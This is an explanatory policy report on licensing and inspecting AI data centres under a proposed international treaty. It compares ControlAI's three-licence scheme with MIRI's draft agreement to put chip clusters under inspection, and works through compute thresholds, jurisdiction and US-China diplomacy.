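# Licensing and inspecting AI data centres under an international treaty

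## What a facility licence is and where AI treaty talks stand

A facility licence is official permission to operate a particular site under set conditions. Operating the site without one is illegal. Nuclear power stations need a licence, and in many countries so do laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens. Several researchers and campaign groups have proposed licensing the large data centres where companies train artificial intelligence. They would put the licences under an international treaty, so that inspectors from outside the country could check whether licence holders comply. No such treaty is in force.

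The proposals differ in how much they would forbid. The campaign group ControlAI would require separate licences for data centres and for the training done in them. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a stricter agreement for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. A coalition led by the United States and China would restrict the scale of AI training and dangerous AI research, while leaving today's safe applications in use. The agreement aims to delay superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, until developers can build it without catastrophic risk. Much of it concerns checking compliance, because Scher and colleagues assume that the parties will not trust one another.

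### Licences and their weaker relatives

Governments have milder tools than a licence. Under registration, an operator tells an authority that its data centre exists, what equipment is in it and who runs it. The authority records this but cannot refuse permission. Under certification, an examiner, often a private one, attests that the site meets a published standard, for instance on security. A site without the certificate can usually keep operating unless a law makes the certificate compulsory. Under liability, an operator needs no prior permission, but people who suffer harm can sue afterwards.

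*Licensing Frontier AI Development* (Smith, 2024), a legal analysis by a RAND Corporation researcher, contrasts licensing mainly with liability. If the harms from the most advanced models could be severe, rules that apply only after the harm occurs may come too late. The threat of damages also deters only defendants who could pay them, and no company could pay for a catastrophe.

Licensing and registration overlap in practice. Smith describes licensing as a system in which developers register with a government body, which then obliges them to follow certain practices. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by independent scientists, describes a scheme in which developers must register before a cloud company may give them large amounts of computing power. This is called registration, but it works as a licence because a developer who has not registered cannot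 train. A permission is effectively a licence if somebody can refuse or withdraw it, whatever the statute calls the document.

### What a regulator could license

Smith divides the making of an advanced AI system into three stages: assembling the hardware, training the model, and deploying it (putting it into use). A regulator could require a licence for each stage. It could also license the operator, as states vet airlines and banks before they open. Smith's closest equivalent to an operator licence is a single licence that a developer obtains before starting work and keeps only by meeting requirements throughout.

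Smith uses Microsoft and OpenAI to illustrate how separate licences would fit together. Microsoft supplied the computers on which OpenAI trained ChatGPT. Microsoft would first need a licence approving its high-performance data centres for training. OpenAI would then apply for a licence to train a particular model in one of those centres, and would need another to offer the finished model to customers. Each licence would let the regulator impose conditions on the company best placed to meet them, such as building security for Microsoft and model testing for OpenAI.

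A cheaper design would license only the release and ask then how the company had trained the model. Smith thinks this leaves a gap, because some dangers arise before release. If a data centre has poor security, a foreign state could steal the finished model, and refusing to license its release later would not help. A developer could also use a powerful model internally and never apply to release it.

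Smith suggests two kinds of licence conditions. Some concern security, such as approved hardware, limits on who can access the model, and programmes against insider threats. Others concern the model's behaviour and would require developers to test for dangerous capabilities at intervals during training, again before release, and continuously afterwards. Smith conceded in 2024 that the science of such testing was in its infancy, and that leading developers were still discovering new capabilities after release. The UN board also judges current techniques for understanding the inner workings of models inadequate for proving anything reliably to an outside party, but it says outsiders could verify, now or soon, how much computing hardware there is, where it is, and how it is divided between uses. Compliance with an international licence is therefore easier to verify when its terms concern hardware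 and computation than when they concern whether a model is safe.

### Training, FLOP and chips

An AI model is essentially a very large set of numbers, called parameters, that determine its output. The parameters start as random values. Training is the computation that repeatedly adjusts them as the system processes enormous amounts of data, and one such computation is called a training run.

The size of a run is the total number of arithmetic operations in it, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations, which are operations on decimal numbers). The speed of a chip or data centre is the number of these operations it performs per second, written FLOP/s. Because chips vary, analysts often express their speeds in H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the speed of a single Nvidia H100 chip, about 10^15 FLOP/s at 16-bit precision (a common number format in AI work).

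Suppose a company uses 100,000 H100-equivalents for 90 days, which is about 7.8 million seconds. Chips spend part of their time waiting for data, so assume that they achieve 40% of their top speed. The run then comes to

100,000 × 10^15 FLOP/s × 0.4 × 7.8 million seconds ≈ 3 × 10^26 FLOP.

A tenth as many chips would reach the same total in 900 days, so proposals need to specify whether a threshold refers to a site's speed or to total FLOP. A limit on speed only slows a large run, whereas a limit on total FLOP rules it out. But an inspector cannot determine that total by counting chips. Somebody has to establish what the chips did and for how long, a problem known as workload verification.

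### Why data centres are the usual point of control

Data and algorithms are also essential to AI, and a treaty could in principle restrict them, but they are easy to copy and hard to see. The UN board bases its case for controlling computing hardware on the fact that it is harder to copy and easier to see. Training at the frontier needs a great deal of hardware, and the board says the amount has roughly doubled every six months for a decade. The machines sit in large physical sites that can be detected. Authorities can withhold chips from someone, which they cannot do with ideas. Chips can also be counted and their speed measured, so a rule can set a numerical limit. Few organisations are involved, since one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes about 90% of the most advanced AI chips and only a small number of developers can afford to use them at the largest scale.

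Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing capacity, estimated in *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity* (September 2026) that the largest AI data centre in operation was Colossus 2, with 946 megawatts of IT power, the electricity that goes to the computers. That is close to the output of a big nuclear reactor. An H100 with its share of the server and network draws roughly 1.4 kilowatts, so this much power would run nearly 700,000 of them. Newer chips do more computation per watt. At 700,000 H100-equivalents, the 90-day run in the example above would take about 13 days. A site this large is hard to hide, but an inspector who visited once a quarter could miss the whole run.

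The argument from hardware has weak points. The need for so much hardware may not last, and if better methods let a smaller cluster produce an equally capable model, a threshold based on chip count would miss that cluster. Rapid growth could also make a threshold too broad. If the largest training run doubles in size every six months, a threshold set at the size of today's largest run would be a sixteenth of the largest run two years later, and would cover many developers nobody meant to regulate. The UN board also points out that smugglers may divert chips before they reach a monitored building, and that a developer can avoid controls at home by renting capacity in another country.

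### A national regulator, an international body and the foreign data centre

National regulators would do most of the daily work of a treaty regime, because a government can pass laws, enter buildings and fine or close companies on its own territory. An international body can do these things only if states let it, but it can address the suspicion that a government will go easy on its own companies, especially when it regards them as a national asset. The usual design therefore has two levels. A national authority issues and enforces licences, while an international body sets common standards and checks on both the national authorities and the sites.

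The UN board's brief describes a simple version, in which a developer notifies its host government or a designated international body before training a highly capable model. The company supplying the computing power grants access only after confirming that the notice exists. At first, the requirement would cover only large training runs. This arrangement saves the regulator a good deal of work, but it relies on a business to turn away paying customers who haven't given notice.

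National regulators need competent staff, who are hard to find because expertise in machine learning sits mostly in companies and universities. For the American regulator, Smith considers the Commerce Department, which has experience with export controls on hardware; the Energy Department, whose laboratories run some very large computers and guard nuclear secrets; and a new agency. Smith suggests that speed may be a regulator's most important quality. A slow or ill-informed regulator could leave dangerous gaps, and an overbearing one could entrench the few companies that can afford to comply.

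It is also not always clear which country's regulator is responsible. For example, an American company might run a data centre in Malaysia and rent it to a Chinese developer. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2026) explains that international law recognises a state's claim over what happens on its territory and over its own nationals, including companies, when they act abroad. The host state and the operator's home state can therefore both assert authority over the same machines, and the state whose citizens use the site may also make a claim. Which state has actual control depends on enforcement power, the company's cooperation and existing agreements.

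Richardson and colleagues collected public information on 775 existing and planned data centre projects outside the United States, up to the third quarter of 2024. American companies operated 18% of the projects but 48% by investment value, a proxy for computing capacity. Among projects with reported AI uses, the American share was 56% by value. Chinese companies operated 5% of the total value, almost certainly an underestimate because projects in China are poorly documented. The researchers could not identify an operator for more than half of the projects. The figures are rough and predate much of the recent building boom.

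Jurisdiction over operators would let a treaty member reach data centres in countries that never joined, through the companies that run them. But the United States also hosts an estimated 54% of the world's computing capacity, according to a Synergy Research Group figure that Richardson and colleagues cite, so well over half of the total may fall within reach of American law through either the site's location or its operator. Other governments might reasonably ask what their own licences are worth. The simplest rule would make the host state responsible for every site on its soil, because its officials are the ones who can enter. But a small host state may have no specialists and little leverage over a company worth more than its economy, so the operator's home state would probably need duties of its own. The American government already treats rented capacity as a gap in its chip controls.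 AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the Commerce Department moved to restrict Chinese access to advanced chips in overseas data centres.

### The diplomacy so far

The United States and China have agreed to far less than a licensing treaty. At a summit in Beijing in May 2026, they decided to start a new round of talks on AI safety, according to Chow (2026) in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*. Officials held the first session in September during trade consultations, China's commerce ministry said in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Later that month, when President Xi Jinping visited Washington, the two governments established a dialogue on risks and benefits, with the next exchange due by November, and agreed to open a channel to communicate about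 AI incidents. Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, notes that the White House fact sheet does not define an incident. The Trump administration prefers to call AI in general "super intelligence", so the dialogue's title does not imply that it concerns the superhuman systems that Scher and colleagues want to prevent.

On 10 November Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the dialogue would include exchanging methods for testing advanced models, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). President Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen nine days later. According to Bessent's account in AsiaOne, they agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. Bessent did not mention a separate session of the dialogue, and it is unclear whether the November round took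 place.

The two governments are far apart on global rules, at least in public. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote after the September summit that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance" (quoted by Stan). China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, has called for the two countries to discuss globally applicable rules and standards, according to Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026). Wang did not mention licences or foreign inspectors, though, and a government risks little by favouring global rules that the other side is sure to refuse.

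Researchers have gone further than their governments. On 24 November 2026 the Safe AI Forum published *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Chinese and Western experts on how each country could check that the other was keeping its commitments. The paper proposes turning broad goals into concrete, checkable claims. For example, "no training run at this site exceeded 10^26 FLOP" would be a better candidate than "this model is safe". The paper discusses three complementary approaches: oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification. This division looks close to one in the UN board's brief, which separates audits by people, software records that are difficult to falsify, and mechanisms in the hardware. Shih and colleagues say the available methods vary in maturity, and expect that arrangements both countries could accept will take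 further research and testing, with regulators and companies involved.

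## ControlAI's proposal for separate data centre and training licences

In 2024 Andrea Miotti, the founder of ControlAI, published *A Narrow Path* with Tolga Bilge, Dave Kasten and James Newport, a three-phase plan for avoiding human extinction from AI. In Phase 0, individual countries would pass laws meant to keep anyone from building superintelligence for 20 years. Phase 1 would add international institutions to stop those laws collapsing under rivalry between states, and Phase 2 would develop the science needed to keep very powerful AI under human control. The licences are part of Phase 0. ControlAI summarised them for legislators in *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems* (2025), a brief of a few pages with general, American and British versions.

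All three versions contain the same three licences. Data centres and cloud providers would need a compute licence if their machines can exceed 10^17 FLOP/s. Developers would need a training licence for any model that takes more than 10^25 FLOP to train, and an application licence for any product built on a licensed model. These licences roughly match Smith's three stages. *Insuring Emerging Risks From AI* describes a similar regime for the United States.

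### One company's three applications

An imaginary company, Tarn, owns a data centre with 4,000 H100 chips. It wants to train a model there, rent out its spare machines, and sell lawyers an assistant that runs on the model. Its chips can perform about 4 × 10^18 FLOP/s, forty times the limit, so Tarn needs a compute licence first.

ControlAI names two conditions for the licence but does not list the documents Tarn would have to file. First, Tarn would have to track its hardware, which presumably means keeping a register of where each chip is and when it leaves the building. Second, it would have to run know-your-customer checks, a practice borrowed from banking. Before renting 2,000 chips to a stranger for two months, for example, Tarn would find out who the customer is and who is behind them. ControlAI does not say how large a rental has to be before the check applies, or how often Tarn must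 report.

The idea of know-your-customer checks comes from Microsoft and several researchers. In *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, Egan and Heim (2023) recommended that the US government require them, mainly of cloud companies. Officials would get early warning of big advances and could target their controls more narrowly. *Governing Through the Cloud* argues more broadly that compute providers should have legal duties, including securing AI systems and keeping records for regulators. The checks would also make it harder to get round American chip controls by renting chips, which is now the easiest way to do so, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026).

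A customer can evade the checks by splitting a job among several providers, each of which sees a harmless fraction of it. Someone would have to pool the providers' records to detect this, and ControlAI doesn't assign that task to anyone. The checks also do little when an operator is its own customer, as Tarn is when it trains its own model.

At 40% of top speed, Tarn's chips would pass 10^25 FLOP after about 72 days. If Tarn plans a longer run, it needs a training licence and must submit a detailed plan for reducing risks, including procedures for shutting the system down. In the general and British versions, the plan must match commitments from the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, where leading companies promised to define the risks they would consider intolerable. The American version instead requires a plan suited to the model's intended use, following the pattern of existing industrial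 safety boards.

Four prohibitions would apply to Tarn whatever the size of its model. It may not build AI that surpasses people at general tasks, or AI that can escape its designated environment. It may not build a system without a safety case, which is a reasoned argument, backed by evidence, that the system will not use dangerous capabilities. Its AI may not improve or develop other AI. When a reader on the discussion site LessWrong objected that this last ban was too onerous, the plan's writers replied that it covers only systems "found" by mathematical optimisation, not software that people write. Another comment pointed out that ChatGPT and nearly all other useful AI systems are found this way.

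In the United States, an independent agency led by a panel of commissioners would decide on Tarn's application. The President would nominate the commissioners and the Senate would confirm them, with neither party holding more than half the seats plus one. ControlAI would accept placing the agency in the Commerce, Energy or Homeland Security departments instead, but advises against the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies, which would have legal difficulty dealing with American companies. In Britain, the AI Security Institute, which currently tests models and has no regulatory powers, would become the regulator. Each country would also have an expert board to set thresholds and order shutdowns, and a scientific group to advise it. ControlAI does not say who signs the licence, how long a decision may take, or what happens if the American board and the commissioners disagree. It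 is also unclear whether one licence covers a single training run or all of a developer's runs.

Tarn would apply for an application licence for its legal assistant. The American version requires it to declare the product's purposes and the sectors it will serve, which is meant to stop a company from getting a general-purpose model approved for one narrow use and then selling it for others. Approval is automatic if the product closely resembles one that already has a licence and adds no significant capability. However, somebody has to judge whether the added capability is significant. The rule is easy to evade if officials accept Tarn's own word, but approval would no longer be automatic if they had to test every product.

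ControlAI says even less about what happens after a licence is granted. It sets no term for any of the licences and no procedure for renewal, suspension or appeal. Only the general version states penalties. If a developer breaks one of the prohibitions, the regulator can revoke its licences, delete its AI systems and pursue criminal charges against it. The full plan is harsher and would let regulators have whole teams dismissed or, in extreme cases, dissolve a company and auction its assets. None of the three briefs mentions inspectors entering a data centre. For a treaty this is the most serious omission, because a suspicious foreign government would have little reason to trust a hardware register if nobody from outside may count the chips.

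The emergency shutdown procedure also needs improvement. Under the plan, the compute provider or the developer can be asked to switch off a dangerous model. A reader who commented on *A Narrow Path* doubted that a company would act quickly if it would lose a lot of money by doing so, and suggested giving the switch to the regulator, which companies could sue if it used the switch needlessly. Hardware might eventually solve both this problem and the lack of a renewal procedure. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes a proposal for chips that would stop working after a set time unless the regulator renewed their cryptographic permit. These chips still need research and development, whereas regulators could already require reports on training runs.

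### What the thresholds catch and miss

At the H100's more exact top speed of 9.9 × 10^14 FLOP/s, the compute threshold corresponds to about 101 chips. These would fit in thirteen standard servers. Running at full speed without a break, they would reach the training threshold in

10^25 FLOP ÷ 10^17 FLOP/s = 10^8 seconds ≈ 3.2 years.

At a realistic 40% of full speed, the smallest data centre that needs a compute licence would take almost eight years to finish the smallest training run that needs a training licence, so in practice it cannot carry one out. Finishing such a run in 90 days would take about 3,200 H100s.

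The wide gap between the thresholds makes it harder to hide a large training run by splitting it across small sites. If a developer combined several sites of a few hundred chips each, the compute licence would still require every site to track its hardware and identify its customers. But thirty sites with 100 chips each would not need compute licences, and together they could reach 10^25 FLOP in a little over three months, or longer if the connections between them were slow. The developer would still be breaking the law by training without a licence, but there would be no licensed provider to notice. Scher and colleagues' limit of 16 H100-equivalents leaves much less room for this.

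Other evasions need no hidden chips. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reports four that the researchers Pistillo and Villalobos identified:

- A developer can take a finished model and improve it with further training that stays below the threshold.
- It can transfer abilities from a large model to a small one, for instance by training the small one to imitate the large one's answers.
- It can train a small model below the threshold and enlarge it afterwards.
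- It can spend more computation each time the model runs, so that the model reasons for longer before answering.

The last of these has become central to the industry. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) argued that governments were writing laws that assumed better AI would come from larger initial training runs, just when companies were turning to longer reasoning.

ControlAI's application licence covers modifications to licensed models, and its four prohibitions also apply below the thresholds. However, developers below the thresholds file nothing, so the regulator would have to learn about a forbidden capability from someone else. ControlAI also does not say what happens when a business builds a product on a foreign model whose developer never applied for a licence.

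The training threshold has quickly become outdated. The Washington think tank CSIS (2025) put the training compute of GPT-4, Gemini 1 Ultra and Claude 3 Opus, among the best models of 2023 and early 2024, at about 10^25 FLOP. If the compute used in the largest training runs has kept doubling every six months, as the UN Scientific Advisory Board reported, the largest runs of late 2026 exceed 10^27 FLOP. A site the size of Colossus 2, with some 700,000 H100s running at 40% of full speed, would pass ControlAI's training threshold in ten hours.

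Other proposals set very different thresholds. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) compared them and found that people proposing international agreements mostly want lower thresholds than national lawmakers do. The lowest, 10^21 FLOP, comes from Miotti himself, in Miotti and Wasil's *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023). A year later his limit was ten thousand times higher. President Biden's executive order on AI, which President Trump has since revoked, required developers to report training runs above 10^26 FLOP. Anthony Aguirre's essay *Keep the Future Human* suggests limits of 10^27 FLOP for training and 10^20 FLOP/s for running models. The table shows how long a site at ControlAI's compute threshold and one with 700,000 H100s would each take to reach these totals, at 40% of full speed.

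| Training threshold | Source | 101 H100s | 700,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^21 FLOP | Miotti and Wasil | 7 hours | 4 seconds |
| 10^25 FLOP | ControlAI; EU AI Act | 8 years | 10 hours |
| 10^26 FLOP | Biden's executive order | 79 years | 4 days |
| 10^27 FLOP | Aguirre | 790 years | 6 weeks |

A single compute threshold won't do everything people want from it. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* recommends using a threshold only as a filter that triggers closer scrutiny, with a procedure for updating it. *Beyond FLOPs* (2026) lists other ways to single out models for regulation, including benchmark scores, revenue and number of users. ControlAI says its regulator would use "general intelligence benchmarks" alongside computation, but doesn't specify a benchmark or score.

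### How a treaty would bind national regulators

Under the usual two-level design, Tarn would not apply to an international office. Its government would have promised the other parties to let nobody on its territory operate a large data centre or train a large model without a licence, and to have its regulator enforce the common prohibitions.

ControlAI's briefs go part of the way towards common rules by proposing the same licences and initial thresholds for every country. But they also let each country's board define its own thresholds. If the American board raised the training threshold to 10^26 FLOP while the British one kept 10^25, developers would have a good reason to train in America. A treaty would have to take this power away from the boards, or allow them only to tighten the common limits. The wording of the briefs suggests this could be sensitive. The general and British versions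 say regulatory decisions should align with "global safety standards", while the American version says "best-practice standards".

In *Taking control* (2023), an earlier work, Miotti and Wasil proposed an international consortium that would certify regulators. Above a "danger threshold", a developer would need a review by a certified regulator, national or international. Above a higher threshold, only the consortium could develop AI. The consortium would have some leverage over a lenient regulator if it could withdraw the regulator's certificate. Scholefield and colleagues describe a related proposal, by Trager and others, in which an international organisation certifies whole states, and certified states restrict their trade in AI products with the rest. A state that lost its certificate would therefore face these restrictions.

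The parties would also need to keep revising the thresholds, and Miotti and Wasil's draft treaty has them meet in Geneva at least once a year to do so. The largest training runs could quadruple in size between annual meetings, and some researchers want a review every couple of months. Better algorithms are a reason to lower the thresholds and the growth of ordinary commercial models is a reason to raise them, so it isn't obvious which way they should move. Experts in the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025) generally agreed that neither governments nor AI companies should set thresholds alone, but normally only governments vote at a treaty conference.

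### Regulators that are not independent

ControlAI wants independent national regulators, and its full plan would protect them from political decision-making. That independence is hard to assume in China. The Cyberspace Administration and the Ministry of Science and Technology, which mainly enforce the country's AI rules, do so unevenly and often in campaigns that follow the Communist Party's priorities. Such an agency would struggle to refuse a licence to a company the leadership regards as a national champion.

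Local governments could also undermine inspections. Chinese provinces compete for AI companies and data centres, and their officials advance by delivering growth. During China's campaign against air pollution from 2013 to 2017, local governments in Hebei and Shandong under-reported emissions and disabled monitoring equipment to protect their factories. They stopped when Beijing sent its own inspection teams, which bypassed them. Officials who depend on a large data centre could similarly warn its operator before an inspection or alter its records.

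The best reply is that other countries need the reports from China's regulator to be correct, which outsiders can check, even if the regulator isn't independent. China's nuclear regulators also sit inside ministries under Party control, and the International Atomic Energy Agency still inspects civil nuclear sites there. Central control may even help against local cheating, as it did with the smog, but it won't help if Beijing itself decides to break the treaty. To guard against that, the other parties would need foreign inspectors, whom ControlAI's briefs leave out, and something that China would lose by cheating. Losing access to foreign chips might be enough of a loss for now, but it will matter less as China makes better ones. Gideon Daniel Giftson T, whose entry to a 2025 policy hackathon appears in Longterm Wiki's *Red Teaming A Narrow Path*, also concluded that the plan gives states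 too little reason to sign.

The American regulator might not be independent either. ControlAI models it on the Securities and Exchange Commission, whose members have staggered terms so that no president can replace them all at once. But in March 2025 President Trump dismissed both Democratic members of the Federal Trade Commission, which has a similar structure. A Chinese negotiator could reasonably doubt that an American AI commissioner would keep the job after refusing a licence to a company that the White House favoured.

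### Small companies and the cost of a licence

Smith warns in Lawfare that excessive rules could entrench a few large companies. That warning applies more strongly to ControlAI's scheme each year, because the training threshold is fixed while computation gets cheaper. A run of 10^25 FLOP takes about 7 million hours on an H100, which would cost $14 million at an illustrative price of $2 an hour. A well-funded start-up can afford that. A rule that once applied to a few very large companies would then apply to many smaller ones, for which a detailed risk plan and months of waiting are a much heavier burden.

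Encode Justice, a youth organisation, and the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, respond to this criticism by supporting tiered licensing. Under the regime they support in the institute's *AI Licensing for a Better Future*, the most capable models would face the strictest scrutiny. ControlAI's design is partly tiered, since a developer below 10^25 FLOP needs no training licence. However, the board would have to raise that threshold as the industry grows to keep the burden on the largest developers. Raising it would conflict with the aim of stopping dangerous models, because these need less and less computation.

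The application licence could affect far more companies than the training licence, because every business that builds a product on a licensed model would need one. Automatic approval would spare most of them a long wait, but they would still have to complete the paperwork. The American version would also fund the regulator with fees from the companies it oversees, as drug makers help fund the Food and Drug Administration. ControlAI expects this to make the regulator act promptly. A flat fee would burden small companies most, so the fee should probably rise with the amount of computing power. Even then, a regulator that depends on fees from licence holders has a reason not to revoke many licences.

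Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer but it contains the answers* objects that licensing makes sense for something scarce, like radio frequencies, whereas anyone can download smaller AI models for free, and many of these are good enough for ordinary uses. This somewhat weakens the charge that licensing entrenches incumbents, because a start-up that builds on a free model below the threshold needs no licence. It also limits what revoking a licence can achieve, since the regulator cannot recall copies of a model once its developer has published the parameters.

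### Whether officials can judge a safety plan

The regulator would have to tell good risk plans from bad ones, and much of the evidence would come from tests for dangerous capabilities. Scholefield and colleagues give several reasons to doubt these tests. Changing the wording of a prompt can change a model's score significantly, and testers cannot foresee every way a model might cause harm. Britain's AI Security Institute has said that its tests cannot certify a system as safe. Scholefield and colleagues also cite the researcher Luca Righetti, who notes that a model that cannot answer hard biology questions is probably of little use to someone building a bioweapon, but a model that can answer them is not necessarily dangerous. The tests are therefore good for clearing weak models but less useful for judging strong ones, which make up most of the models that need a training licence.

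Miotti and Wasil put the burden of proof on the developer. A developer that cannot provide positive evidence that its model is safe gets no licence, so officials who are unsure would refuse a model rather than approve it by mistake. Ideally, the developer would have to explain how its model reaches its conclusions. Miotti and Wasil acknowledge that no developer can currently do this, and would settle for a broader risk assessment. Insisting on the explanation would amount to a ban on training above 10^25 FLOP. If a risk assessment were enough, officials would be reading assessments by people who know the systems far better than they do. The officials might come to rely on the companies' own engineers, as American aviation officials relied on Boeing's when they certified the 737 MAX.

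The people in Britain best able to assess such a plan already work at the AI Security Institute, which is a good argument for ControlAI's choice of it as regulator. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* opposes that choice and recommends making the AI Security Institute independent without giving it regulatory powers, because those would threaten its standing as a trusted technical body. A separate licensing office could take the AI Security Institute's advice, but it would need its own specialists to judge whether a company's objections to that advice were sound.

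## MIRI's draft agreement to put all large chip clusters under inspection

The agreement that Scher and colleagues drafted for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in November 2025 depends on foreign inspectors, whom ControlAI's briefs leave out. Officials from other countries would monitor every large cluster of AI chips in the member states. No company could start a medium-sized training run until an American and a Chinese inspector had both approved it in writing, and larger runs would be illegal. The draft has fifteen articles with a commentary, and Scher and colleagues describe its numbers as guesses that need further study.

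### Which clusters a country must declare

The agreement covers any cluster faster than 16 H100-equivalents. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few individuals own that many. ControlAI's compute licence starts at about six times the agreement's threshold. Chips count as one cluster if they are in the same place, if the links between the machines carry more than 25 gigabits per second in total, or if they work together on one job over any network. Three ordinary eight-chip servers in the same building would be covered.

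Each government would have 120 days after the agreement took effect to find these clusters and bring them into declared facilities. It would submit a register of the chips' locations, types, quantities and serial numbers, and update it at least every 90 days. Anyone who wanted to move chips would need approval, and the government would have to give 14 days' notice so that inspectors could watch. Broken chips would stay on the register until officials had supervised their destruction, so that an owner couldn't report working chips as scrap and install them elsewhere.

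Owners would keep their chips, and a large data centre could stay where it is once inspectors had fitted monitoring equipment. Owners of clusters below about 1,000 H100-equivalents would generally have to move their chips to a shared site and use them remotely, as cloud customers do.

The agreement would in effect license sites, although declaring one resembles registration in that nobody decides in advance whether it may exist. An operator would need the continuing consent of the agreement's technical body, which could order a country to concentrate its chips in fewer places. The body would also continuously monitor what the chips were doing, and the operator would have to switch them off if the body could not establish that they were staying within the rules.

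Inspectors would also follow new chips from the factory to a declared site, and production would stop at any factory they could not monitor. Countries outside the agreement would normally be unable to buy AI chips, but could still rent chips located in member states. Most of the relevant factories are in Taiwan, which could not easily sign a treaty alongside China. Taiwan already accepts international nuclear inspections through an arrangement with the United States, without belonging to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and Scher and colleagues suggest doing the same for chips.

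### Permission for each training run

Training runs below 10^22 FLOP would need no permission. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need approval, and anything above 10^24 would be illegal. The ban would start lower, at 10^23 FLOP, for further training of models that existed when the agreement took effect. These limits are far below current practice. Scher and colleagues counted between 50 and 100 models that had passed 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025. The agreement would let people keep using those models.

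Tarn, the imaginary company with 4,000 H100s, could keep its data centre but would have to give up the model it planned to train under ControlAI's licence. Its chips would reach 10^24 FLOP in about a week. If it settled for a run half that size, its government would first have to report the run to the technical body and provide all the training code and data, with an estimate of the FLOP. Staff would examine this material under supervision and could not remove data or storage devices from the site. The American and Chinese inspectors would have to be physically present, check that the code used only methods on an approved list, and both sign. During training, the technical body could ask for copies of the partly trained model and order a pause if its abilities looked worrying.

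An ordinary facility licence lets its holder do the same kind of work repeatedly until the licence expires or the regulator withdraws it. Tarn would instead need new permission for every run above 10^22 FLOP. Runs above 10^24 FLOP would normally be banned, however good Tarn's safety plan. The technical body could grant carve-outs for safety tests, self-driving cars, medical technology and "other activities deemed safe" by its director-general, and some of these could allow runs above 10^24 FLOP under supervision. The "deemed safe" category is broad enough to become the main route for commercial training, if both governments wanted it to. Tarn would not, however, need ControlAI's application licence to sell lawyers an assistant built on an existing model.

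The limit of 16 chips follows from the training thresholds. Scher and colleagues assume that the chips run at 8-bit precision, which doubles an H100's speed to about 2 × 10^15 FLOP/s, and that they achieve half of it:

16 × 2 × 10^15 FLOP/s × 0.5 = 1.6 × 10^16 FLOP/s.

At this speed they take about 7.3 days to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24. With 16-bit arithmetic and 40% of top speed, they would take 18 days and five years. A small undeclared cluster could therefore complete a run that needs approval, but would be too slow for most people who wanted to do a banned one.

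The limit gives much less protection against further training of existing models. Under the same optimistic assumptions, sixteen H100s would take 73 days to reach the 10^23 FLOP threshold at which such training is banned. The parameters of many powerful models are already public, so someone with a lawful, unmonitored cluster could download one and break the rule in that time. Whistleblowers might report the violation, but the register would not help detect it.

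### Two governments with a veto

An Executive Council has the highest authority. Its only initial members are the United States and China, which could admit others. Scher and colleagues prefer a small Council because it can respond quickly, and because no agreement would work without these two countries. The Council sets general policy and appoints the director-general of the technical body for a four-year term. It acts only by consensus, and either member can veto the technical body's decisions. The technical body does the daily work, such as keeping the registers and proposing changes to the thresholds. If waiting would be dangerous, the director-general can change a threshold immediately, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the Council approves it.

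This is a big change from an earlier version, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the website If Anyone Builds It. That version had a 15-member council, elected mostly by the other parties, which approved inspections by majority vote. It also treated a medium-sized training run as approved if the authority had not answered within 30 days, a period the authority could extend. In the later draft, neither national inspector has a deadline or a duty to give reasons. An inspector could hold up a foreign company's model because it competed with one at home. The other government could retaliate, and a French or Indian developer would depend on the goodwill of both.

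Developers in third countries would also have to share their secrets more widely. In the earlier version, the authority would normally keep information about approved runs to itself. The later draft requires the technical body to pass everything it receives, unfiltered, to the American and Chinese governments so that each can check compliance independently. The two governments distrust each other and may not sign without this access. But the access is hard to reconcile with the promise to protect training data from unauthorised disclosure, because it authorises the two governments most interested in the data to see it.

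The consensus rule also weakens challenge inspections, which are modelled on those in the Chemical Weapons Convention. Any member could request one at a suspicious site. Once the Council agreed, the host country would have 24 hours to admit the inspectors, and officials could meanwhile search people and vehicles leaving the site. A country would face at most 20 such inspections a year. But since the Council needs consensus, China and the United States could each block inspections on their own territory. Leaving the inspected country out of the vote would solve this. With only two members on the Council, though, each could then inspect the other whenever it liked, up to the annual limit, and perhaps neither would accept that.

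Enforcement has a similar problem, because the Council could not find the United States or China in violation without the accused country's agreement. A government accused of cheating would have to acknowledge the complaint within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. If the Council found a violation, it could demand more monitoring, make the offender give up chips, or call for sanctions. As a last resort, any member with credible evidence that someone was trying to build superintelligence could act without the Council's prior agreement. It could sabotage the project electronically, seize its chips or bomb the data centre. It would have to explain publicly what it was attacking and when it would stop, and the other members would promise not to retaliate. The Council would review the attack afterwards.

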